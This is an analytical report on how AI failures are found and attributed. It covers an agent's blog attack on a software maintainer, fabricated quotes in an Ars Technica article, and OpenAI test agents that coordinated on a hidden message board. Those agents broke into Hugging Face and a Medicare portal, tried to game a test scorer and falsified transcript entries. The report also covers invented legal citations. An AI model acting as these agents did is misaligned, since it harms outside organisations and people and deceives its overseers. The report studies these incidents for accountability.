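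Shambaugh asked the owner to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. He wrote that whoever deploys such an agent is responsible in theory, but finding the computer it runs on is impossible in practice. OpenClaw requires no registration, and no company can switch off all the copies. "Impossible" is probably too strong, because GitHub and the companies that supplied the models may hold payment details or connection records that a court could order them to disclose. But a volunteer programmer with a damaged reputation is unlikely to start a lawsuit. Meanwhile, the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

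Public records provide some evidence about how the agent operated. Shambaugh used a method suggested by a reader, Robert Lehmann, to assemble the account's GitHub activity. The account was active at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The activity rules out one person typing everything without sleep, but someone could still have sent the agent a single instruction after Shambaugh closed the submission. He acknowledged that the question was still open.

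There were reasons to suspect more human involvement. 404 Media pointed out that Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, contained a lot of obviously human activity. An early Tsinghua University study that Shambaugh cites estimated the human share on Moltbook at 54%. People had been exaggerating what these agents did on their own, and the idea of an agent taking revenge on a programmer made a very good story.

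The agent's own statements did not settle the matter. In one comment, it wrote that it had not received guidance to stop arguing with maintainers until after the attack, which suggested that a person was supervising it. But in the same comment, it named its own account as the one that had deployed it. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised against relying on it much.

### The operator's account

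The operator came forward in an anonymous post six days after the article appeared. FeedBagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun* quotes a line from the post, "I'm not going to tell you who I am". The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between models from several companies. Shambaugh noted that, as a result, no single company had a full picture of what it was doing.

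By this account, the operator sent the agent mostly short messages. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before publication, and said they had only told the agent afterwards to act more professionally. One clause of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently missing a "not".

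The operator had also told the agent to blog frequently, so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. The public website was therefore the operator's main way of supervising the agent. The operator was the only person who could have stopped it, but could see its posts no earlier than the public could.

They shared what they said was the agent's personality file, which OpenClaw calls SOUL.md. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It also told the agent not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh was struck mainly by how tame the file was. Getting a model to misbehave often takes elaborate tricks to defeat its safeguards, but this file was a page of plain English that didn't tell the agent to harm anyone.

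OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator did not know where the two combative instructions had come from. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator wrote that they could not tell which model had introduced or changed some of the lines, and that they assumed contact with Moltbook had altered the file. The operator has an interest in appearing less involved, but this explanation is quite possible because the default file invites the agent to update it.

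Outsiders could check very little of this. The operator published the account on the agent's own blog, which is good evidence that they controlled it but not that their story is true. The agent had also posted a personality file, which matched the operator's except for several missing lines at the end. Since the operator controlled both sources, the match adds little. The messages between operator and agent around the time of the attack, along with earlier versions of the file, could settle whether the story is true. Public logs cover only the agent's actions on GitHub.

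Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are one man's estimates, though he had studied the evidence closely. In favour of autonomy, he cited the speed of the research, the AI-like style of the article compared with the operator's misspelled post, and the agent's later apology. Against it, he cited the anonymity, the six-day wait and the possibility that the operator had invented the account. The speed and style show only that AI wrote the text, which could also be true if the operator directed or approved the attack, so 75% may be a little high.

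Shambaugh thought it mattered less than people assumed whether an operator ordered the attack or the agent started it, because cheap and untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. That is a reasonable warning to future targets, but the difference matters a good deal for attribution. An operator who ordered the attack would have used a tool to harass someone, while one who did not would be closer to negligent. Chan and colleagues' comparison with negligent hiring fits the second possibility well. By their own account, the operator did not keep track of changes to the agent's personality file and usually told it to answer comments without asking them. They also kept it running for six days after the article appeared and, as Shambaugh noted, did not explain why.

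The case does not clearly involve a responsibility gap in the philosophical sense, because a person set the agent to work and could have stopped it, but nobody knows that person's name. Shambaugh said he had found clues to the operator's location and demographic, and chose not to publish them because he did not want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account then went inactive on GitHub.

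### The withdrawn Ars Technica article

While the operator was still silent, a text-only failure misrepresented Shambaugh. On Friday 13 February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations that it attributed to his blog but that he had never written. He had set up his blog to block AI systems from collecting its text, and he guessed that a chatbot had been unable to open the page and had generated plausible quotations instead.

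Shambaugh pointed out the error publicly, according to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*, and Aftermath reports that readers, including members of Ars Technica's community, noticed it too. Readers could compare the quotations with the blog post that the article linked to. The same check exposed the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, but here it took minutes and didn't require a legal database.

Accounts differ on how long the article stayed up. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that Ars Technica removed it two days later. However, a comment on Shambaugh's blog quotes a forum message in which a longtime Ars Technica staff member said that it was Friday afternoon and the site had already pulled the story. MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* also places a first notice on the Friday. The forum message is second-hand, but it is more specific and better explains the sequence,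 so the site probably withdrew the article within hours and published its full explanation on Sunday.

In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher acknowledged that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called their publication "a serious failure of our standards". The reporter, Benj Edwards, apologised and took responsibility. He said he had been working from bed with a fever and had tried to use an "experimental Claude Code-based AI tool" to extract exact quotations, according to Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Ars Technica later dismissed him.

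Although Claude Code is an agent, this was a chatbot failure in the sense that matters for discovery, because the quotations reached the public only because Edwards used them and Ars Technica ran the article. People had a chance to catch the error before publication and missed it, much as the lawyers and the commissioner did in the California dog case, whereas nobody had to approve the Rathbun article.

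Shambaugh discovered both failures quickly because each publicly attributed something to him and he was paying attention. Spotting the failure in the Ars Technica article took no unusual technical skill, since any reader could have followed the link. Understanding the Rathbun article took more background, and Shambaugh thought his experience with AI agents had made him unusually well prepared for it.

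Responsibility took two days to establish in one case and remained unresolved in the other. Shambaugh argued that the Ars Technica episode showed the ordinary system working, because the site had a reputation to protect, its readers knew whom to criticise, and it corrected the record. But he objected that the site had removed the article entirely, which some people took to mean that his story about the agent was false. He asked the site to restore the original text with a clear statement of what was wrong with it.

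His wider conclusion, that autonomous agents break this system, goes further than the comparison supports. Ars Technica is a named publisher and the Rathbun operator is anonymous, and that difference alone could explain who accepted responsibility. An anonymous blogger who published quotations invented by a chatbot would be just as hard to hold to account. Replit's agent acted directly on a customer's database, and the company still accepted responsibility within a week.

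The agent did add a difficulty that naming its operator would not remove. Edwards could describe what he had been trying to do when the false quotations got into his article, and his editors could question him. Even if the Rathbun operator had given a name and told the complete truth, they might not have been able to explain how "Don't stand down" got into the file.

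## Agents that entered outside computer systems in 2026

In the middle of 2026, AI agents that companies were testing or training broke into other organisations' computers. An intrusion may be harder for the owner to notice than a deleted database. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, caught an attack by OpenAI's agents within days in July. An OpenAI agent had also broken into an Australian government website in June, but the intrusion went unnoticed until OpenAI searched its old records.

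### A weekend attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, so it noticed them within about two days. It later reconstructed 17,613 actions, beginning on 9 July with preparations outside its systems, according to the blogger Dubach's summary of its timeline.

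Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had notified law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face could tell an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know which model powered it. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

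OpenAI found the connection three days later, partly by luck. On 19 July its security software flagged unusual activity in its own research systems. Agents had broken into those too, in actions that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

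The agents were identified on 20 July, nine days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems, and OpenAI announced this the next day. Each company needed evidence that the other held, which is the difficulty Chocron and colleagues described. Hugging Face's evidence included a fairly direct clue in the server name, but OpenAI's report does not give the date when the clue was found. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July, and identifying them could have taken much longer.

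### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI had evidence of the underlying behaviour well before the attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces it to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. Others began leaving notes too, and the server became a message board for agents that were supposed to work alone. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.

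On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the server, and investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which also erased the board, and resumed cybersecurity testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had created a new board.

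OpenAI says that the existence and significance of the message board were not apparent to the leaders who handled the response in early July. But its responders had identified the board eight days before that response began, and what they knew had not reached the people who decided whether testing should resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

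A busy engineer could reasonably have ignored a note asking for a file, which looks harmless, but ignoring an agent that took control of a company server is much harder to excuse. The on-call staff could have advised stopping the test on 27 June, so first notice of the dangerous behaviour arguably came that day, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The discovery in July was quick only when measured from the start of the attack.

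### Seven hundred agents from one company

After 20 July, it was clear that the agents were OpenAI's, but not what each had contributed or why they had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study those questions, and they spent six days on its premises. Two work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

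OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in its tests. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

It was easier to count the agents than to determine how much of the attack to attribute to each one. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and, early the next day, the first way to extract data from the company's servers. Another reproduced the method and posted its version on the board, and hundreds more then joined in. A third was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the attack's main coordinators.

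A fourth agent had organised much of the earlier work on the board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments there while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. By the day of the attack, its share of assignments had fallen to around 5% as other coordinators became more active.

Removing any one of these agents might not have prevented the attack. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined. The agents ran on only two models and shared their discoveries, so if one agent had stopped, another could probably have taken over its part.

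No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in a test program, and many agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one that reasoned it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The agents may have treated such messages as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which could explain this, but the investigation did not test that explanation.

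How the agents divided the work makes little difference to who must answer for the attack, because OpenAI developed, deployed and operated all of them. It matters more for preventing another attack, because an engineer who blamed a single faulty agent might fix that agent and leave in place the message board through which the plan spread. If several companies had been running the agents, the division of work would also have affected how much each owed Hugging Face, and establishing which agents did what would have required every company's logs.

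### Why they attacked

Early reports, including The Decoder's, described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass a test called ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the test.

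ExploitGym asks an agent to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for around 30% to 40% of the targets, which they did not intend. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had obtained a flag in the wrong way. Because they already had the answers, they turned to Hugging Face hoping to find other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked, rather than an answer key.

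OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so agents with a working flag could have submitted it and received credit. The agents broke into another company's systems because they wrongly assumed they had to get around such a check.

OpenAI's post, published on the same day as the investigators' report, still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. But the two accounts partly agree. The same post reports that many agents continued to attack Hugging Face days after finding the right flag, because of what they assumed about the scorer. It also describes an agent looking for ExploitGym solutions on another outside service on 9 July. The search for answers may have first led agents to outside systems, and the scorer may then have become the main reason for the attack that followed. The investigators' explanation better fits the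 evidence about the attack itself.

The investigators' transcripts contained reasoning the agents wrote before and during their actions, whereas Replit's agent explained its deletion only afterwards. A model's written reasoning may still omit something that influenced its behaviour, but a plan written before an action is harder to dismiss as an invented excuse.

### What the investigators could not check

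OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that ended in the alert of 19 July. The researchers could establish what the agents did, but the agreed questions did not cover how OpenAI had handled the incident, whether its safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. An inquiry into responsibility would have needed to address most of these questions.

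OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, though the wording is probably somewhat gentler than an adversarial investigator's would have been.

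The records were incomplete, and agents had altered some of them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified while developing ways to deceive the scorer. All the falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. Although a chatbot's transcript may be missing or hard to interpret, an ordinary chatbot cannot rewrite it.

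The researchers also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, which was too much for three people to read. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that an attacking agent had deceptively labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The researchers found no sign that their analysis agents had lied, but they were not confident that they would have caught a lie. The conclusion about motive probably depends more on these summaries than the count of agents on the board does, so the conclusion about motive deserves less confidence.

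### An older intrusion comes to light

After the July attack, OpenAI searched its records for other times its agents had done things nobody intended. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the work and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. One of those notified was Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

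In June, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a Services Australia portal that publishes Medicare statistics. The portal refused some of its requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

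The agent got past the restrictions and opened non-public files. According to OpenAI, it read aggregate health statistics, a list of internal files, and parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

The intrusion happened between four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia. Accounts based on OpenAI's dates put it on 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, Australian time, and the company emailed Services Australia in the early hours of 10 September. The gap is often given as 84 days, which counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the gap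 was 83 days, with 54 days before OpenAI documented the intrusion and 29 more before it told the agency.

OpenAI found the intrusion in its own agent's records, so it knew immediately which system was responsible. In the July case, identifying the system required matching evidence from two companies.

### Why the agency missed it

Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government has not clearly explained the failure in its later announcements or in the documents it released in November.

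The known facts suggest a few reasons the intrusion was hard to notice. The portal was an old, standalone system containing statistics that officials considered non-sensitive, so monitoring it was probably not the agency's highest priority. Researchers routinely used it to request data, which may have made an automated visitor stand out less. The agent deleted nothing, and OpenAI found no sign that it had set up continuing access, so the portal would have looked normal afterward.

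Sophistication is a less convincing explanation for why the agent went undetected. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". Once Services Australia knew what to look for, its staff could check their logs against OpenAI's description. If those logs went back to June, the agency had evidence of the intrusion all along. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

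Hugging Face caught a much larger, unrelated attack on its systems, and OpenAI recognised its own agents in it. OpenAI then searched back far enough to find the Medicare intrusion, which had happened more than three weeks earlier. Without the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare intrusion might still be unknown.

### Twenty-nine days and a shared inbox

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI told Australia it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon gave much the same reason at the hearing but admitted that the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

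Checking first had some merit, because a mistaken warning could have sent a government agency looking for an intrusion that never happened, and OpenAI was reviewing a very large number of other cases. But the delay left the portal at risk, even though the agent had taken little. For 29 days OpenAI knew about the intrusion and the portal's owner did not, while the weakness the agent had used remained available to anyone else who found it. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

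OpenAI added to the delay by sending its warning to an inbox for security reports from the public, which Services Australia's staff checked only once a day. They opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the intrusion. The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers learned of the breach on 19 September, and Albanese announced it publicly on 24 September.

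Services Australia was responsible for a small part of the slow response. OpenAI took 29 days to send the email, and Services Australia closed the portal about five and a half days after receiving it, a period that included a weekend.

OpenAI notified the victim much faster when the victim already knew about the attack. It contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the day after the alert, by which time Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion and gone to law enforcement. No one outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion in Australia. The slower notification there may reflect weaker pressure to disclose, but two cases cannot establish that. OpenAI also needed Hugging Face's help to understand the July attack, whereas it already had the records of the Medicare intrusion.

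OpenAI reported a later Australian case faster. Kwon said that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and so had told the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The figure is OpenAI's own, and it is unclear whether the 48 hours began with the access or with its discovery. Still, the faster report suggests that much of the earlier delay came from how OpenAI supervised its agents and handled incidents, both of which it could change.

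### The disclosures by Anthropic and Google

Intrusions by Anthropic's and Google's models also became public months after they happened. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, beginning in April, at least three months earlier. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and had found no similar cases involving Australian websites. If the same review uncovered the three intrusions, nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic noticed them, because it disclosed them only nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the July attack. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered outside systems in May, more than three months earlier. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт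 Австралії*, a brief news report from bzh.life, says that the model reached the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, and calls it the first known case of its kind, which can't be right if Anthropic's earliest event was in April. Without the date on which Google noticed the intrusions, it is impossible to tell how much of the delay came before their discovery.

### Tests and training rather than products

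Many of these agents were being tested or trained when the incidents happened. This is the main reason to be careful when comparing them with chatbots such as Air Canada's or ChatGPT, which failed while serving ordinary customers. The Medicare agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that only a small number of OpenAI staff used. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the model could do without them.

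The cases may therefore overstate how often agents in public use break into other systems. Wijk and colleagues think the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they did not test this. The agents in the July attack had also received tasks that required hacking, many of them impossible, and far more computing effort than most customers would pay for. The Medicare case is harder to discount for these reasons, because that agent had the kind of research question about public spending that a customer might well ask.

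Similar incidents involving public products might be harder to resolve than these, which happened during testing. OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and kept the records, so it could search billions of runs and accept responsibility for what it found. No single company could have searched the full history of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. If a similar agent run by a customer entered a government portal without damaging anything, the customer might never investigate, and the model's developer might have only part of the evidence.

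### Reporting rules and the delay before discovery

Two Australian inquiries have dealt with the Medicare breach. One was a rapid review by government agencies, which the government ordered in September. The other is the parliamentary committee on AI that heard Kwon's testimony. Parliament established the committee on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026), eight days after OpenAI recorded the breach but before the government knew about it.

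Most of the new facts since that hearing concern the official response. The documents showing how the email moved through the government were released on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The Australian Federal Police told the committee that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but the absence of an investigation does not establish that. Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, and no court has considered those questions.

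On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations. It plans to require AI companies to report harmful incidents and to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties and evaluate models independently, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told Parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that it was currently up to them whether to notify. The government will also consider a new offence that would apply when a company's model engages in harmful activity and the company has failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

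The government has not yet settled how long companies will have to report, and when that period begins matters just as much. A deadline that ran from the company's discovery could have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI spent checking its facts, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion. It might even give a careless company a reason not to search its records, since the reporting period would never begin if the company found nothing. The review proposed some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly, which could reduce that incentive. Shortening the delay before discovery would also require companies to monitor their agents while they run.

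## Failures that no record captures

Services Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only because OpenAI reviewed its old records. Other failures became known because an opponent checked a citation, a customer complained or a family looked through a phone. A failure that nobody has noticed has no discovery delay to measure, so any average leaves it out. Differences between the average known delays for chatbots and for agents therefore partly reflect who was looking for failures and for how long.

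### What Charlotin's database counts

Invented legal citations are probably the chatbot failure with the best public count. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began listing cases in April 2025 because he could find little data on how common they were. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives his total as 2,334 cases in late November 2026. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from decisions. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

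Charlotin lists cases where a court or tribunal found or implied in its decision that a party had relied on material invented by AI, typically a false citation. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though he includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. He does not try to track all fake citations. On a strict reading, *H. C. v. Contreras* might not qualify, since the opinion never mentions AI, even though an invented case helped get the ruling reversed.

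Totals also depend on what is counted. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 entries as of October. Charlotin had 59 British cases earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A few months of growth explain some of the gap, but Lee, a barrister, also includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that his entries are not always separate judgments.

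Charlotin's list gives the date of each decision, but not when the party filed the false citation or when somebody first doubted it, which are the dates a comparison of delays would need most. Only three of the 50 newest entries in a copy from early 2026 name the AI product involved. Another 44 give the tool as "implied", and three give it as unidentified.

Researchers could recover some of the missing dates from court files. When a court's order did not name the lawyers who had filed the false citations, a researcher at Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies the internet, looked for their names in the docket. Searching for the dates in 2,334 cases this way would be slow, and it would still cover only the failures that courts noticed.

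### A count that rose and then fell

The list grew very fast at first. In 2025, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put it at 129 cases, more than 30 of which Charlotin had added that May. By 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026).

Charlotin had come to think the rise had levelled off, and his newer figures show a decline. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) uses the same database to argue that the problem is accelerating, citing 574 American cases in the first half of 2026 against 526 in all of 2025. Both sets of figures can be right, because the first half of 2026 could exceed all of 2025 even if its second quarter had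 fewer cases than its first.

The decline is probably real but smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if the quarters are based on the date of decision. When the list had 912 cases, at least 50 were decisions from January 2026, so at most 862 were from earlier years, and he must have added at least 82 older decisions since. The recent quarters will presumably grow in the same way, and the figure for the unfinished fourth quarter is the least reliable.

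Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, but he may also be searching less. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that he was getting tired of maintaining the database. Nobody has shown that this affected the numbers, but a record that depends so heavily on one person could shrink for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

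In *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, Keckley (2026) reports a legal scholar's warning that the risks of using AI in litigation now extend past invented material. A reader can tell that a case is invented by looking up its number, but has to read a real decision to tell that a brief misdescribes it. According to Legal Reader's summary, LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors in the recorded cases and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. These shares cover only the errors that somebody caught, and misdescribed cases could easily be the largest group among the rest.

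### False citations that the other side also missed

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the 2025 decision whose standard the court later applied in Torres Campos, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the appellant's opening brief were invented. His lawyer said he had written the brief himself and then used ChatGPT to improve it. The opposing lawyers had good reason to check the quotations, but they answered the brief without noticing the fabrications, which the California Court of Appeal found on its own. The court fined the appellant's lawyer $10,000 but refused to make him pay his opponents' legal fees, partly because they had not alerted the court.

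If the judges had been less careful, *Noland* would have produced an ordinary ruling on an employment dispute, and no list would include it. Eugene Volokh, the law professor behind the Volokh Conspiracy blog, thinks many false citations escape notice this way. This is an informed guess, but other cases make it plausible. In May 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana found seven false or misrepresented quotations while reviewing a motion, The Straits Times reports. In a Mississippi case soon afterwards, lawyers on both sides had filed AI-assisted briefs citing nonexistent cases.

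Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes another example, *Dec v. Mullin*, from March 2026. A lawyer cited two non-existent cases for a legal standard that nobody disputed, so the other side probably had little reason to look them up. The appeal judges criticised the lawyer and, more mildly, the opposing lawyers for missing the fake cases. The lawyer denied using AI and later admitted copying the cases from another brief, which could not be located. If that is true, an earlier brief contained the same two fake cases, and there may be no record that anybody noticed.

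Records also miss some of the quickest discoveries. In the Louisiana case, a law clerk found false quotations in the first draft, and the lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them. The public knows about the clerk's discovery only because the lawyer filed the new version without reading it and then had to explain himself to the judge. When a lawyer deletes an invented case before filing, no court writes a decision about it. An average discovery time based on court decisions therefore leaves out many errors that somebody caught within the hour, as well as those that nobody has caught. Nobody knows which group is larger, so the average could be too high or too low.

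According to Bloomberg Government, an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their fake citations. Such awards give lawyers a financial reason to check their opponents' citations more carefully. If they do, the number of recorded cases could rise while the number of false citations stays the same.

### One documented case in 41,000

Charlotin himself concludes that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". A rate of one documented case for every 41,000 US court cases seems to support him, but its origin is unclear. With the 1,492 American cases listed in October 2026, that rate implies a total of about 61 million court cases. American courts reach totals of that size only if they include traffic tickets and other routine matters, most of which never involve a brief that cites precedents.

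Counting only federal cases gives a rate of about one documented case in 880, more than forty times the other rate. The UNC Law Library reports that about 720 of the American cases in the database at the start of June 2026 were federal. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson put the number of federal civil cases pending in 2025 at 633,000. The resulting ratio isn't an error rate either, because the 720 cases built up over several years and are not all civil, while the 633,000 are those open at one time.

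A different total would not fix the more basic problem that nobody checked the other filings. A rate of one in 41,000 is correct only if none of the other 40,999 cases contains invented citations, and all anyone knows about those cases is that they are not on the list. To estimate how often invented citations occur, someone would have to sample filings at random, including those from cases that ended quietly, and look up every citation.

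Something close to this has been done in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections. It found that references to nonexistent works rose sharply once language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Screening by the collections and by journals caught only a fraction of them. The fraction that goes unnoticed in court may be quite different, because court filings are harder to audit than scientific references and are read by opponents. Even so, the difference in scale is hard to ignore, since science had also been relying on reviewers and readers to notice errors.

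### What ChatGPT invents, and what software can catch

The ChatGPT experiment by Liu and colleagues gives proper error rates because they checked every case citation the models produced. All eight models had once been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, which many people without lawyers are likely to use. The team worked backwards from filings that had already got someone into trouble, so its requests may be harder than the average legal request. But the count leaves out real cases cited for things they never held, so the rates are a lower bound on all citation errors.

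These rates are per citation, and a document usually contains several. If a brief has ten citations, each with the same independent chance of being false, the 1.23% rate that the team measured for the best model of 2024 would put at least one false citation in about 12% of such briefs. GPT-5.1's 6.57% rate would put at least one in about half. False citations probably cluster in particular briefs, which would lower both figures, but the example shows why the number of citations matters even when models improve.

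The newest model in the experiment dates from late 2025, so the experiment did not measure how often models from late 2026 invent cases. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* relays a report in *Nature* on an analysis of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newer models almost never cited academic works that do not exist. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review and covered academic references, not court cases, but it fits Charlotin's explanation for the recent decline. Liu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the number of filings with false citations was growing steadily and that the problem would not correct itself. The decline in the second and third quarters is evidence against steady growth, at least for the filings that courts notice.

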